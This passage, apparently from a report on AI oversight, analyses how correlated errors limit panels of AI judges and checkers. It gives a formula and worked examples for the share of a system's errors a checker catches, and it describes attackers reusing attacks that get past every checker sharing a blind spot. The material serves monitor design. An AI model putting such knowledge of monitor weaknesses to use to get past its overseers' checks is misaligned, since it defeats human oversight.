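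A panel can be less accurate than its best member because each vote counts equally. Suppose a strong judge is wrong 5 percent of the time and joins two weaker judges that are each wrong 30 percent of the time, with all errors independent. The weaker judges outvote a correct strong judge on 0.95 × 0.3² of questions, or 8.6 percent. On another 2.6 percent, the strong judge and at least one weaker judge are both wrong. The panel is therefore wrong on about 11 percent of questions, more than twice as many as the strong judge alone.

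Hossain and colleagues' tests of AI judges on RewardBench lead to the same conclusion. Even if the errors of their five small models had been independent, a majority vote would have been right only about 78 percent of the time, below the leading models' average of 92 percent.

A vote of the three leading judges would probably be only slightly more accurate than a single judge. If their errors were independent, voting would cut the error rate from 8 percent to about 2 percent. But Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56, and with that correlation the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated errors, gives a rate of about 7 percent. If wrong labels caused part of the correlation, the judges' real mistakes overlap less than this suggests. Voting also cannot remove a bias they share, such as their preference for models similar to themselves.

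### What to measure

Someone who adds a checker wants to know what share of the original system's errors it will catch. For yes-or-no questions, this follows from the formula for joint errors in the previous section. Let the original system be wrong at rate p₁ and the checker at rate p₂, and let ρ now be the correlation between their errors. Dividing the rate at which both are wrong by p₁ gives the share the checker misses, and the rest is the share it catches:

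1 − p₂ − ρ · √((1 − p₁) · p₂ · (1 − p₂) / p₁)

A checker can therefore miss errors because it is inaccurate or because its mistakes resemble the original system's. The table compares two hypothetical checkers for a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Checker | Error rate | Error correlation | Errors caught | False alarms on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the same developer | 5% | 0.5 | 62% | 1% |
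| Weak, from another developer | 30% | 0.1 | 56% | 28% |

The strong checker does better on both measures, although its errors are much more like the original system's. If its correlation with the original system rose to 0.7, it would catch only 49 percent of the errors, fewer than the weak checker. The number of developers would be the same in both cases, so counting developers does not help in choosing a checker.

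An overseer can directly measure the share of the original system's mistakes that the checker catches. This requires questions whose answers come from outside both systems, such as from solved endgames, recorded events or careful work by experts. The overseer runs the original system on these questions, then counts how many of its mistakes the checker flags and how many of its correct answers the checker wrongly flags. If the checker flags 80 of 100 mistakes, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so detecting small differences between checkers takes many more examples.

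A test of whether a second system catches the first one's errors should use errors the first system really made. Planting errors in its answers is easier, but people tend to plant the kinds they already know about, so the test would leave out a blind spot that both systems share. Nobody would have thought to test Go programs on large rings of stones, for example, before an attack exposed the weakness.

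A second checker should be judged by how many errors it catches that the first one misses. Suppose checker A catches 80 of 100 real errors. Checker B catches 70, but A also catches 65 of those, so together they catch 85. Checker C catches only 40, but A misses 15 of those, so A and C together catch 95. C is therefore a better partner for A than B is, even though it catches fewer errors on its own, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms. C might be a system from A's own developer trained on different data, or a simple hand-written rule.

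Averages over ordinary questions are not enough if someone is trying to fool the system, because an attacker can keep using any attack that works. Suppose each of three checkers lets through 10 percent of attacks. If they all let through the same 10 percent, an attacker who finds one of those attacks gets past all three. If each lets through a different 10 percent, with no overlap, at least two checkers stop every attack. Testing each checker separately would give the same scores in both cases. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) criticizes current robustness tests for missing this difference. An overseer should therefore count how many of the attacks that succeed against the original system also get past the checker.
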